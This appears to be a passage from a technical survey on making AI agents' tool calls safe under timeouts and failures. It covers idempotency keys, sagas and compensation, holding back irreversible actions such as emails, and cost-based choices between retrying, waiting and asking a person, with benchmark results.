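Under these conditions, an agent that keeps resending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement gets exactly one effect in all five hidden states. The proof has two halves:

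- *There is at most one effect.* Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original, a copy that the network delivered twice and the agent's own retries. The service carries out only one of them.
- *There is at least one effect.* The agent stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, and the service sends one only if the effect exists.

The effect of retrying the $1,200 charge depends on which of the five states the first request is in. If the first request never ran, the retry charges the card. If it ran and the reply was lost, the retry returns the receipt. If it is still in transit, whichever copy arrives first charges the card and the other does nothing. If the request covered three customers and stopped after two, the retry charges the third. If the network delivers two copies, the service ignores one.

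Unlike checking, resending a request under its original key doesn't require a limit on how late the original can arrive. In the invented example of a thousand writes, ten timed out. An agent that resent all ten under their original keys would end up with one charge for each, whatever mix of lost requests, lost replies and slow services caused the timeouts.

The proposition also relies on three assumptions that its conditions don't state. The first attempt must carry the key, or the service can't match the retry to it. The service must remember the key for as long as any copy of the request could arrive. And an acknowledgement must eventually get through, or the agent will keep resending forever. This last assumption fails when Stripe's v1 API has saved a 500 error. Stripe meets the proposition's first two conditions by returning the original outcome, so the customer won't pay twice. But that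 outcome is an error that never becomes an acknowledgement, so the agent can't finish by resending.

### Deciding what counts as the same action

All of this assumes that the sender knows when two requests are the same action. That is hard to guarantee with a model, which may reword a retry or make two identical calls on purpose. The key has to satisfy two requirements:

- Two calls meant to produce one effect must have the same key, or the service may duplicate the effect.
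- Two calls meant to produce two effects must have different keys, or the service will leave one out.

A random key for every call meets the second requirement but not the first. Stripe's libraries can generate keys automatically, which protects the retries a library makes itself. But if the model calls the billing tool again, the library treats the call as a new operation and generates another key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose retries span separate calls or restarts to create and save their own key and send it with every attempt.

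A key calculated from the call's contents has the opposite strengths. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues made each key by hashing the task's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data, so identical calls get the same key, even after the program restarts. This method assumes that identical calls within a task are the same action. If a customer orders two $25 gift vouchers for the same friend and the agent makes a separate but identical call for each, the service will issue one voucher and answer both calls with its details. The error is easy to miss because both calls appear to succeed. If the customer orders only one voucher and the model rewords the gift message when it retries the call, the hash changes and the friend gets two vouchers.

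UndoBench was unlikely to expose the problem with rewording because its harness repeated failed calls automatically instead of having the model write them again.

*The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* recommends creating the key by hashing the arguments together with the tool's name, the session ID and the ID of the model's tool call. Each call has its own ID, so the two vouchers get different keys. But a model's retry also has a new ID, so it gets a new key and can cause a duplicate. The recipe therefore protects only against retries by the software below the model, although the article lists the model as a source of repeated calls.

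Another approach, which Stripe suggests, is to derive the key from something the action concerns, such as a shopping cart's ID. For the $1,200 charge, the key could be "charge-invoice-1042", which stays the same however the model describes the charge. A frontier model can sometimes create such a key without help. In one LIMBO episode, Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release under the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon". When the acknowledgement got lost, the model resent the post with the same key, and only one post appeared.

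A key of this kind works only if each invoice or cart needs the action once. It would block the second of two $600 instalments on one invoice. It would also cause trouble if the bank declined the first card and the customer supplied another, because the new request would have the old key but different contents. In these cases the key needs an extra part, such as an instalment or attempt number. The harness should raise the attempt number only after establishing that the previous attempt failed and has stopped running. If it raised the number after every timeout, each retry would have a new key.

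| Choice of key | The model rewords a retry | The customer wants two identical purchases | The program restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random for every call | Duplicate | Both go through | Duplicate |
| Hash of the arguments | Duplicate | The second is missing | Safe |
| Invoice or cart number | Safe, or an error about changed contents | The second is missing if both share the number | Safe |
| Random, saved once for each intended action | Safe if the harness recognises the retry | Both go through if the harness tells them apart | Safe |

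The last row is closest to what Li recommends, which is for the harness to fix one key per intent and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. A harness could do this in four steps:

1. When the model first requests the charge, the harness saves the full request with a new random key.
2. If the outcome is unknown, the harness marks the action as unresolved.
3. If the model calls the same tool for the same invoice while the action is unresolved, the harness treats the call as a retry. It sends the saved request and key, whatever new wording the model has used.
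4. Once the outcome is settled, the harness closes the action, and any later charge gets a new key.

Saving the request matters as much as saving the key, because if the harness attached the old key to the model's newly worded call, a service that compares the whole request with the original would reject the call.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that applies a similar principle by giving each operation one lasting identity before the operation first contacts an outside service. Every later stage keeps that identity. If a crash leaves an operation's outcome unknown, the runtime records it as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the call after restarting. This solves the restart problem, but something must still determine whether a new call from the model belongs to an existing operation.

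The harness cannot always tell from a call alone whether it is a retry or a new action. If a customer asks for two vouchers and the first order times out, an identical order from the model may be a retry of the first or the order for the second. The harness could ask the model to label each call as a new action or as a retry of a particular earlier one. It could also number the required actions before starting, so that "voucher 1" and "voucher 2" have separate keys. Both methods rely on the model to match calls to actions correctly, which it usually has enough information to do, since it has the customer's request and can identify which order it is trying to complete. Neither method requires the model to determine whether the first order went through.

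### Tests with keys on every write

In LIMBO's standard setup, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li then ran the same tasks with a tool contract in which all eleven accepted one, and mentioned the new option in each tool's description. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, without being instructed to.

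The table shows the duplicate rates by fault. In the last column, the harness also attached keys automatically and checked before retrying.

| Fault | Standard contract | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, with help from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 500 error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
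| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The biggest improvements came in late commits and redelivery, the two faults that checking can't resolve.

To explain the remaining late-commit duplicates, Li sorted the retries by what had happened to the key:

| What the agent did | Retries | Retries that led to a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the original key | 432 | 0% |
| Sent the first attempt without a key | 56 | 68% |
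| Made up a new key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

Proposition 2 predicts the zero in the first row, since LIMBO's services were programmed to meet its conditions. The zero confirms that the simulator works, but it isn't evidence that real services are equally reliable. The number of retries in each row is more informative about agents. They reused the original key in 432 of 490 retries, or 88%. Their main mistake was leaving out the key at the start, and they rarely changed a key later. In one case where an agent did, it added "-retry1" to the end, apparently treating the key as a label for the attempt instead of the action.

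A service could prevent most of those mistakes by refusing any request without a key, as the draft standard recommends for operations that require one. The agent would get a 400 error before anything happened and would include a key in its next attempt.

UndoBench reports a similar improvement in a narrower test. Sah and colleagues first attached keys to every call that changed something, but services recognised them in only three of the twelve workflows. For the two small Llama models, recovery from a lost acknowledgement rose from 43% with naive retry to 53% with keys, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit was concentrated in workflows whose services supported keys, with recovery rising from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. The five workflows with no protection did not improve.

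The researchers then made the services in all twelve workflows recognise keys and ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on them. Recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. The keys and how they were generated stayed the same, so the difference came from the services. This suggests that sending keys helps an agent little unless the receiver is known to use them. In LIMBO's standard contract, for instance, the tool for social media posts has a field for a key, but only one of the four platforms uses it.

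Duplicates caused none of the 21 failures that remained among runs the agents could otherwise complete. In 17, the model's own interface returned an error before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the service correctly blocked the duplicate, but the model then wrote an empty or unreadable call for the next step.

Both experiments used services that never lost a key. UndoBench stored its keys in memory for the length of each run and did not test server restarts. The results therefore show how much agents gain from a working key system, but not how often real ones fail because of crashes or expired records.

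### Problems that keys do not solve

A key covers one request to one service, so separate keys can't complete a series of requests that stopped partway, as in UndoBench's half-finished workflows. LIMBO's partial batches, by contrast, resumed under a single key and caused no duplicates.

Agents can also bypass a key unintentionally. If a request to one payment company times out, an agent may retry the charge through a second company, which has no record of the first company's keys. Two agents working on the same invoice can also charge the customer twice if each creates its own random key. They need to share a key or use a rule that gives them both the same one.

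A service can't determine from an idempotency key whether anyone still wants the action. Suppose a charge times out because the request got lost, and the customer cancels the order an hour later. If the agent then resends the charge with the original key, the service will charge the customer once for a canceled order. The agent or harness has to check that the order still stands before each retry. It also has to read the tool contract correctly, since a description of how a key works can mislead a model.

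An idempotency key also cannot correct a mistake in the request. If the model enters $12,000 instead of $1,200, the service will charge $12,000 once, and every retry will return the same receipt.

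## Compensating transactions and holding back irreversible actions

If a service has charged a customer $12,000 instead of $1,200, the agent can only counteract the charge with a compensating transaction, in this case a refund, because no key or query can undo it. Compensation also helps when one step of a longer task fails after others have succeeded, because the agent can cancel the finished steps instead of leaving the task half done.

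### Sagas

The method comes from databases. A long-running transaction holds on to data that shorter transactions need. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions that commit separately, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all of them succeed or compensating transactions make up for the ones that ran. McCaffrey (2017) proposed distributed sagas, which apply the idea to requests sent to several services.

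Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use sagas for language-model agents and write one as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

where each T is a step and the C with the same number is its compensation. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps, with invented prices:

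| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a hotel for $400 | Cancel the hotel, for a $40 fee |
| 2 | Book a flight for $600 | Cancel the flight |
| 3 | Email the customer a confirmation | None |

If the airline replies that the flight is full, the saga cancels the hotel and stops. The customer has lost $40 and has no trip, but owes nothing more.

The same rule can go badly wrong if the flight call times out. The saga cancels only the hotel, because the rule is based on the assumption that a failed step changed nothing. That holds for a database transaction, which happens completely or not at all, but the airline may have booked the flight before the timeout. In that case, the customer has no hotel and a $600 flight booking that the agent recorded as failed.

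Oxide, a server manufacturer, warns its engineers that a saga does not run a failed step's own compensation. Its guide requires every step to end with a known result, so a step that times out must repeat its request until it gets a definite answer. The guide also requires the receiving service to treat the repeats as one request, because repeating is unsafe otherwise.

When a step can fail halfway, Oxide's engineers add a step just before it that does nothing, and attach the compensation to that added step. If the real step fails, the saga runs that compensation, which cleans up whatever the failed step left behind. In the trip example, the saga would cancel both the flight and the hotel after a timeout, whether or not the flight had been booked.

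In the invented figures used earlier, 100 timeouts came from 40 lost requests, 50 lost replies and 10 slow requests. With that mix, the number of customers left with an unwanted flight depends on how the saga treats the timed-out step:

| Response to the timeout | Unwanted flights per 100 timeouts |
|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel only | 60 |
| Cancel the hotel, and the flight if the airline can find it | 10 |
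| Cancel both, and have the airline refuse the booking if it arrives later | 0 |
| Resend the flight booking under its original idempotency key | 0, and the trip goes ahead |

### Why compensation is not undoing

Refunding a duplicate charge returns the money, but the charge may already have caused another of the customer's payments to bounce. An email is harder to undo because the agent can only send a correction, and the customer may already have read the first email and left for the airport.

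A compensation may not be able to restore the earlier state, even inside one company's own systems. When Oxide's software deletes a virtual disk, some steps permanently destroy data. If a later step fails, the compensation marks the disk as faulted, because its old status would now be false. The user can then start the deletion again.

A saga can go wrong when only some of its steps have a compensation, as happened in an earlier version of the process. The first step removed the user's ability to request the deletion, and it had no compensation. When a later step failed, the saga reversed the second step, and nobody could then run it again.

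Other people and programs can also act on the result of a step before the saga reverses it. Oxide notes that a saga may pause between steps for days, for example while engineers repair the program that runs it. If a colleague sees the hotel booking during the pause and arranges a dinner nearby, the dinner will still be in place after the saga cancels the hotel.

### Compensating when the outcome is unknown

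After a timeout, the agent may have to cancel something without knowing whether it exists.

**The original action never happened.** Suppose the airline deducts $600 from a prepaid account for each booking and refunds it for each cancellation. If the booking request is lost and the airline processes the cancellation anyway, it refunds $600 it never took. The airline therefore has to check that the booking exists before cancelling it.

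**The cancellation arrives before the booking request.** The airline replies that there is nothing to cancel, then receives the request and books the flight. The agent believes it has dealt with the flight, so nobody cancels it. This is another late commit, and it accounts for the ten unwanted flights in the second row of the table.

A refund issued as compensation can also time out, leaving its outcome unknown. Repeating it may pay the customer twice, and giving up may leave the customer out of pocket. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* advises developers to make the steps of a compensation idempotent, for example with a key, so that the system can resume from wherever it failed.

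Distributed sagas add a stricter rule that a service may reject a booking but must never reject a cancellation. Otherwise, a saga could get stuck with only some of its steps undone. Real services can't always follow this rule. For example, an airline won't refund a flight that has departed.

A record at the receiving service can solve all three problems. Apache Seata is open-source software for transactions that span several services, and Apache Seata's *Alibaba Seata Resolves Idempotence, Dangling, and Empty Rollback Issues in TCC Mode* describes its version. The caller gives each step an identifier, and the service keeps a table that can hold only one record per identifier. Applied to the flight, it works like this:

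| Message that arrives | Record the airline finds | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | None | Writes "tried" and makes the booking |
| Booking | Any | Refuses the booking |
| Cancellation | None | Writes "suspended" and has nothing to cancel |
| Cancellation | "Tried" | Changes the record to "rolled back" and cancels the booking |
| Cancellation | "Rolled back" or "suspended" | Reports success and does nothing more |

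The "suspended" record makes it safe for a cancellation to arrive before the booking. When the late booking arrives, the airline tries to write a record for it, finds the identifier taken, and refuses the booking. The customer ends up without a flight whichever message arrives first. If both arrive at once, the database lets only one of them write the first record. Seata writes the record and makes the change in the same database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other.

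Once the airline confirms such a cancellation, the agent also knows that no flight is booked and that the first request won't produce a booking later. It can then book again under a new identifier, or drop the trip, without finding out what happened to that request. A read-back can't rule out a later booking unless the provider limits how late a request can take effect.

This depends on two features that ordinary services often lack. The agent must be able to cancel using an identifier it chose itself, because the airline's confirmation number was in the lost reply. The service must also keep the record for as long as any copy of the booking could arrive. Seata's published code queues the record for removal after refusing one late booking, so another copy could get through once the record is gone.

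### Holding back what cannot be reversed

An agent can avoid some of these problems by choosing when each action happens. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by whether a later action can reverse them and whether the software can delay them:

| Class | Examples | When the action runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file, changing a database row | Immediately | The software restores the old contents |
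| Reversible at a cost | A refundable purchase, a hotel with a cancellation fee | Immediately | The software cancels it, and the fee remains |
| Bufferable | Writing to local files or memory | When the task is settled | The software discards it |
| Irreversible | An email, a bank transfer, a physical action | When the task is settled | The software discards it |

An action's reversibility can change over time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday, cost $40 to cancel on Saturday and be non-refundable after that, so a fixed reversibility label on the hotel tool would be wrong for part of the week.

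For the trip, the harness would accept the model's request to send the confirmation email but hold the email until both bookings were settled. If the flight booking failed, the harness would discard the email, so the customer would not be told that the trip was booked.

Holding works only for an action whose result the agent doesn't need yet. If the harness also held the flight booking, the agent would not learn whether a seat was available or what confirmation number to put in the email.

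Services can avoid this problem by splitting an action into a reservation and a confirmation. Apache Seata's *In-Depth Analysis of Seata TCC Mode (1)* describes the usual form, Try-Confirm-Cancel. "Try" checks that the resource is available and reserves it, "confirm" makes the reservation final, and "cancel" releases it. The agent would ask the hotel to hold a room and the airline to hold a seat, and would confirm them only after both were held.

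If a request for a hold times out, the worst result is an unused hold, which is much less harmful than an unwanted ticket. If the confirmation times out, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to complete or undo the booking. Under Seata's rules, a successful reservation guarantees that the confirmation will succeed, so the harness can keep resending it until the service acknowledges it.

That guarantee depends on the service honoring it. If the airline loses the reserved seat after the hotel has confirmed the room, the agent still has to cancel a finished booking. Many services, including email, also offer no way to reserve first.

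### How Atomix settles a task

Atomix is a layer of software between an agent and its tools that combines compensation with holding back. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which states what the tool affects, which class its actions belong to and how to reverse them. The trip would go through these steps:

1. Atomix opens a transaction and gives it a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work.
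2. It runs the hotel and flight calls at once, so that the agent receives the real confirmations. It records each booking along with its cancellation.
3. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued.
4. When every call has returned or stopped, the software that runs the agent seals the transaction. Nothing can join it after that.
5. Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same bookings has finished, and checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed.
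6. If all is well, Atomix commits: it sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. If not, it aborts: it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

The wait in step 5 protects against other agents. Atomix keeps a counter for each resource, called its frontier, that shows how far work on that resource has progressed. A transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

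where e(T) is the latest epoch among its reads and effects. Suppose one agent cancels a hotel booking at epoch 7 while another, at epoch 8, changes the dates of the same booking. The frontier can't reach 8 until the cancellation has finished. Atomix then sees that the booking has changed since the second agent read it, and makes that agent start again from the new state instead of changing the dates of a cancelled booking.

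Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In the hardest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or unreversed effects. They compared Atomix with simplified versions of other methods, including checkpoint replay, which restores a workflow's saved state and reruns the workflow.

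They also set up 500 cases in which the agent requested an email but the task then had to stop, so the email should never go out. In a final test, four agents changed two shared orders and sent confirmations while faults occurred.

| Method | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty | Clean success, lost replies only | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean runs, four agents with 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
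| Atomix | 57% | 63% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 57% | 200 | 25% |
| Saga | 7% | 43% | 400 | 24% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 3% | 20% | 0 | 63% |
| No protection | 0% | 30% | 500 | 17% |

The remaining methods in the first test also scored between 3% and 7%. The column for lost replies comes from separate runs in which each call had a 10% chance of losing its reply. When duplicate delivery was the only fault, Atomix scored 67%, compared with 73% for no protection.

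On recovery alone, Atomix and checkpoint replay are effectively tied. The 57% and 53% are 17 and 16 successes out of 30. A longer comparison of 114 runs, at the lower fault rate of 10%, gave 59% and 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two methods differ in how they handle emails. Checkpoint replay can restore the agent's memory but can't unsend an email, and running the steps again may send it a second time.

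Sagas did worst of the protected methods on emails because they sent each message when the agent asked and could not retrieve it afterwards. Try-Confirm-Cancel sent no invalid emails but recovered badly from ordinary faults, so the ability to hold back an action doesn't ensure good recovery. In the final test, its 63% result was not statistically different from that of Atomix. The main advantage Mohammadi and colleagues claim for Atomix in that comparison is less work for developers, at about 17 lines of code per tool compared with 50 for Try-Confirm-Cancel.

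Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails and, like the other methods, delivered all 500 valid ones. But blocking the invalid emails depended on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of them. In a separate test of labelling mistakes, a wrong class let through 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials, and a missing compensation let through 35. Describing a tool's effects too broadly caused no errors, because it only makes Atomix wait more than it needs to.

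Compensations can also fail in Atomix, which labels the effects they fail to undo as unresolved. In a test where the researchers made 30% of compensations fail, these labels were right in all 600 trials. With the labelling switched off, Atomix wrongly reported 36 of the 600 trials as clean.

Even with Atomix, it can be unclear whether an action took effect. In its basic procedure, Atomix records a booking after the tool returns, so a flight that the airline booked just before a timeout may be missing from the list of bookings to cancel. Mohammadi and colleagues exclude such cases from the guarantee on irreversible actions, and Atomix relies on idempotency keys to make retries safe.

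Holding the email only postpones the problem. When Atomix sends it, that call can time out too, leaving it unclear whether the customer received the message. If a transaction holds two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so it may complete the first and fail to complete the second. It can then only report which one went out.

### Who chooses the compensation, and when

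In Atomix, an adapter's author chooses the compensations before any task begins. Three other agent systems leave the choice to someone else or until later.

| System | Who chooses the compensation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | The developer who writes the tool's adapter | Before any task |
| SagaLLM | A language model | After planning the task, before the first action |
| Robust Agent Compensation | The agent's developer, otherwise the tool's provider, otherwise a language model | Before the task, or after a failure if the model has to choose |
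| Cordon | Nobody in advance | After an external action has gone out and needs correcting |

SagaLLM plans the whole task first. In Chang and Geng's travel example, a model proposes itineraries and the customer picks one. The system then builds a workflow that pairs every booking with its cancellation. If a booking fails, it runs the cancellations, replans the affected part of the trip and asks the customer to approve the new plan. With compensations chosen this early, a developer could spot a step that has none before any money moves. The weakness is that the plan must anticipate what can go wrong.

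*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that logs every tool call and decides what to reverse only after a failure. RAC first retries the call if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it reverses everything in the log, latest first, and reports this to the agent. It looks for each compensating action in the developer's settings, then in an annotation that the tool's provider can add under the Model Context Protocol. If it finds none, it asks a model.

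In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and a plain agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every time. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, but the result gives no reason to expect that a better model makes compensation reliable.

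In another task, machines broke down permanently and the agent had to stop gracefully. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its public code did not run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

When a flight booking times out, RAC's published procedure has no step for checking whether the booking took effect, so the first retry may book a second seat. Rollback covers only completed calls, so it skips the timed-out booking, which RAC has marked as failed. Even if RAC tried to cancel that booking, it would lack the confirmation reference that the cancellation tool in the paper's example requires, because the airline's reply never arrived.

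RAC also treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless operations, such as printing text, would not raise errors. But it means RAC handles sending an email, which nothing can reverse, the same way as printing text. In Atomix, the developer labels the email as irreversible and the system holds it back.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) relies least on compensation. It makes local file changes in a separate copy and holds every outward action in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the task as a whole, then either releases everything it has approved or discards both the copy and the outbox.

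Chen and colleagues designed this mainly to catch harmful combinations of steps, such as an agent reading a log that contains a secret key, summarising it and posting the summary to a chat channel. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45 workflows with this kind of risk. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because these results concern unwanted actions, they don't show how well Cordon handles lost replies.

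Cordon's recovery rules cover unknown outcomes. If Cordon crashes after releasing an action, it resends the action only if it has evidence, tied to an idempotency key, that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the action's destination, what the message was based on and what it last observed, and leaves the case for audit or compensation.

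## Deciding whether to retry, wait, check or hand over

Suppose the $1,200 charge has timed out, the billing service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and a query for the charge has found nothing. The agent can charge the card again, wait and look again, give up, or ask a person. It could follow a rule about evidence that permits a retry only when the retry cannot cause a duplicate, or it could compare how much harm each possible mistake would do. These two approaches often lead to different choices.

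### When the evidence justifies a retry

Liu and colleagues write the rule behind RetryBench as a formula:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here a is the proposed retry, including any key it carries, o is what the agent has observed, and c is the tool contract. W(o, c) is the set of hidden states compatible with both. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∀ means "for every". The formula therefore permits a retry on either of two grounds:

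- The retry carries a key that the service guarantees to honour for the same operation with the same contents, and the key has not expired.
- In every state compatible with the evidence, the original request has ended without any effect and cannot take effect later.

A new key, or one added only on the retry, does not qualify, and an empty query result usually doesn't either.

The formula also works only if W contains at least one state. If the agent's observations contradict the contract, no state fits both, so W is empty. Any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so the formula would permit any retry. Liu and colleagues therefore require the software to reject the contradiction instead.

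In their simulator, a weak "not found" can occur in three states. The table shows how many times the customer would be charged in each state if the task were the $1,200 charge.

| What the agent does | The original never ran | The original is still in flight | The original worked but is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | One | One | One |
| Retries without that key | One | Two | Two |
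| Waits, or leaves the matter open | None | One | One |
| Reports the task as complete | None | One | One |

A retry without the original key gives the right result in only one of the three states. Even then it is unjustified, because the agent has the same evidence in all three. In one version of an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 41 of 120 replayed decisions ended with exactly one effect and a finished task, but 11 of those 41 came from unjustified retries.

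Agents that learn from their own runs can show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had 11 models write lessons from scripted runs in which an agent used one of two tools. New sessions of the same models then saw the full record of both tools' reliability and chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, sessions that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note. Asking the models to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%.

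A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. This suggests that agents are more likely to drop a good habit after bad luck, such as a sound retry that happened to fail, than to pick up a bad habit from a lucky retry. But the experiment was about choosing tools, so it is only indirect evidence about retries.

### What each mistake costs

The rule about evidence gives the same answer whether a duplicate would cost ten cents or ten thousand dollars. An expected-cost calculation takes the stakes into account. Let p be the chance that the original charge has taken effect or will, D the cost of a duplicate charge, and M the cost of a missing one. Then

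expected cost of charging again = p × D

expected cost of giving up = (1 − p) × M

Charging again is cheaper when p × D < (1 − p) × M, which rearranges to

M ÷ D > p ÷ (1 − p)

In the earlier example, where the query misses 30% of completed charges, 25 of the 65 empty results came from charges that had gone through, so a retry after an empty result had a 38.5% chance of creating a duplicate. In the other 40 cases the charge had never run, so the right-hand side is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625. A retry without a key is better than giving up only if a missing charge is more than about 0.63 times as bad as a duplicate.

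The other invented cases from that example give very different thresholds:

| What the agent knows | Chance of a duplicate | A retry beats giving up if a missing charge costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timeout | 60% | 1.5 duplicates |
| Empty result, 30% of charges hidden | 38.5% | 0.63 duplicates |
| Empty result, no lag | 20% | 0.25 duplicates |
| Empty result, no lag, overloaded service | 71% | 2.5 duplicates |
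| Empty result, no lag, faulty router | 4% | 0.04 duplicates |

Neither mistake normally costs the full $1,200, since the business can refund a duplicate and collect a missing payment later. It still has to spend staff time, pay bank fees and deal with annoyed customers. Suppose a missing charge costs $20 and a duplicate costs $50. The ratio of the two is 0.4, which is below 0.63, so the agent should give up rather than charge again. Giving up costs $12.31 on average, compared with $19.23 for charging again.

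Giving up is still a poor choice if the agent can wait. Once the lag has passed, 15 of the 65 charges that seemed to be missing will show up, and the agent need do nothing more about them. For the other 50, the chance of a duplicate is the 20% of the case with no lag, assuming that no late request lands during the wait, so charging again costs $10 and giving up costs $16. The better choice has switched from giving up to retrying. Averaged over all 65 cases, waiting and then retrying where necessary costs

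(50 ÷ 65) × $10 = $7.69

plus whatever the delay costs. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls this the option value of continuing. Waiting doesn't change the agent's beliefs on average, but it lets the agent choose a different action depending on what it learns.

### Asking a person

Suppose a person can always find out what happened, at a cost of $5 in time. The agent's options then compare as follows:

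| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Charge again now | $19.23 |
| Give up now | $12.31 |
| Wait for the lag, then charge again if the charge is still missing | $7.69, plus the delay |
| Ask a person now | $5.00 |
| Wait for the lag, then ask a person if the charge is still missing | $3.85, plus the delay |

The best order is to gather the cheap evidence first and interrupt someone only if it doesn't settle the question.

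DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general threshold for this choice. If a mistake costs c_w and a person's labour costs c_ℓ, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − c_ℓ ÷ c_w

If asking a person costs $5 in labour and a mistake costs $50, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. An agent about to charge again after the lagging query has a 61.5% chance of being right, so it should ask.

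This threshold assumes that the person always gets the answer right. Shaikh allows for a helper who is right with probability q, which lowers the threshold at the last opportunity to ask to

q − γ ÷ L

where γ is the cost of asking and L the cost of a mistake. Shaikh's helper is a stronger model, but the formula works for a person too. If the person is right 90% of the time, asking costs $5 plus a 10% chance of a $50 mistake, or $10 in total, and still beats giving up at once. At 80% it costs $15 and does not. An employee who can ask the billing company about its queue is therefore worth much more than one who sees only the same lagging list as the agent.

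### Where the two approaches go wrong

The cost comparison is reliable only if the probability is accurate. If the agent doesn't account for the lag, it will estimate the chance of a duplicate at 20% instead of 38.5%. It will then charge again at an average cost of $19.23, when giving up would have cost an average of $12.31. The same error can affect many customers at once, because an overloaded service raises the chance of duplicates for every charge in progress.

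Agents' own estimates are a weak substitute for real counts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports stated confidence above the real success rate. Its scores help to rank cases by likelihood of success, but they need recalibrating before they can be used as probabilities. Training can narrow the gap. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewards for accurate confidence reduced the calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and success, from 0.42 to below 0.12. All three papers concern success at a task, not whether a particular charge went through.

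Models also differ in how readily they hand over when they know the probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model became more likely to act than to escalate. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, so a company that swapped one for the other would get very different behaviour. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, though adding extended reasoning brought it to 79%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, the model made almost no errors when the prompt included the accuracy figure, but its share of correct choices fell to about 84% without it.

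Comparing only duplicates and missing charges can leave out other damage. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had crashed after completing some of its writes. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did lasting harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample duplicated something. The others deleted the user's data or made a wrong new write, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. These agents had not lost any replies, so the rate does not apply to timeouts, but an agent that rewrites its plan after an error can do other harm besides repeating a call.

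The rule about evidence needs none of these estimates, and it still covers a disastrous state that is unlikely. But it can be too cautious, because it forbids an unkeyed retry after an empty result even if the chance of a duplicate is one in a million and the missing action is urgent. It also doesn't determine what to do instead, so the agent still has to weigh waiting, asking and giving up.

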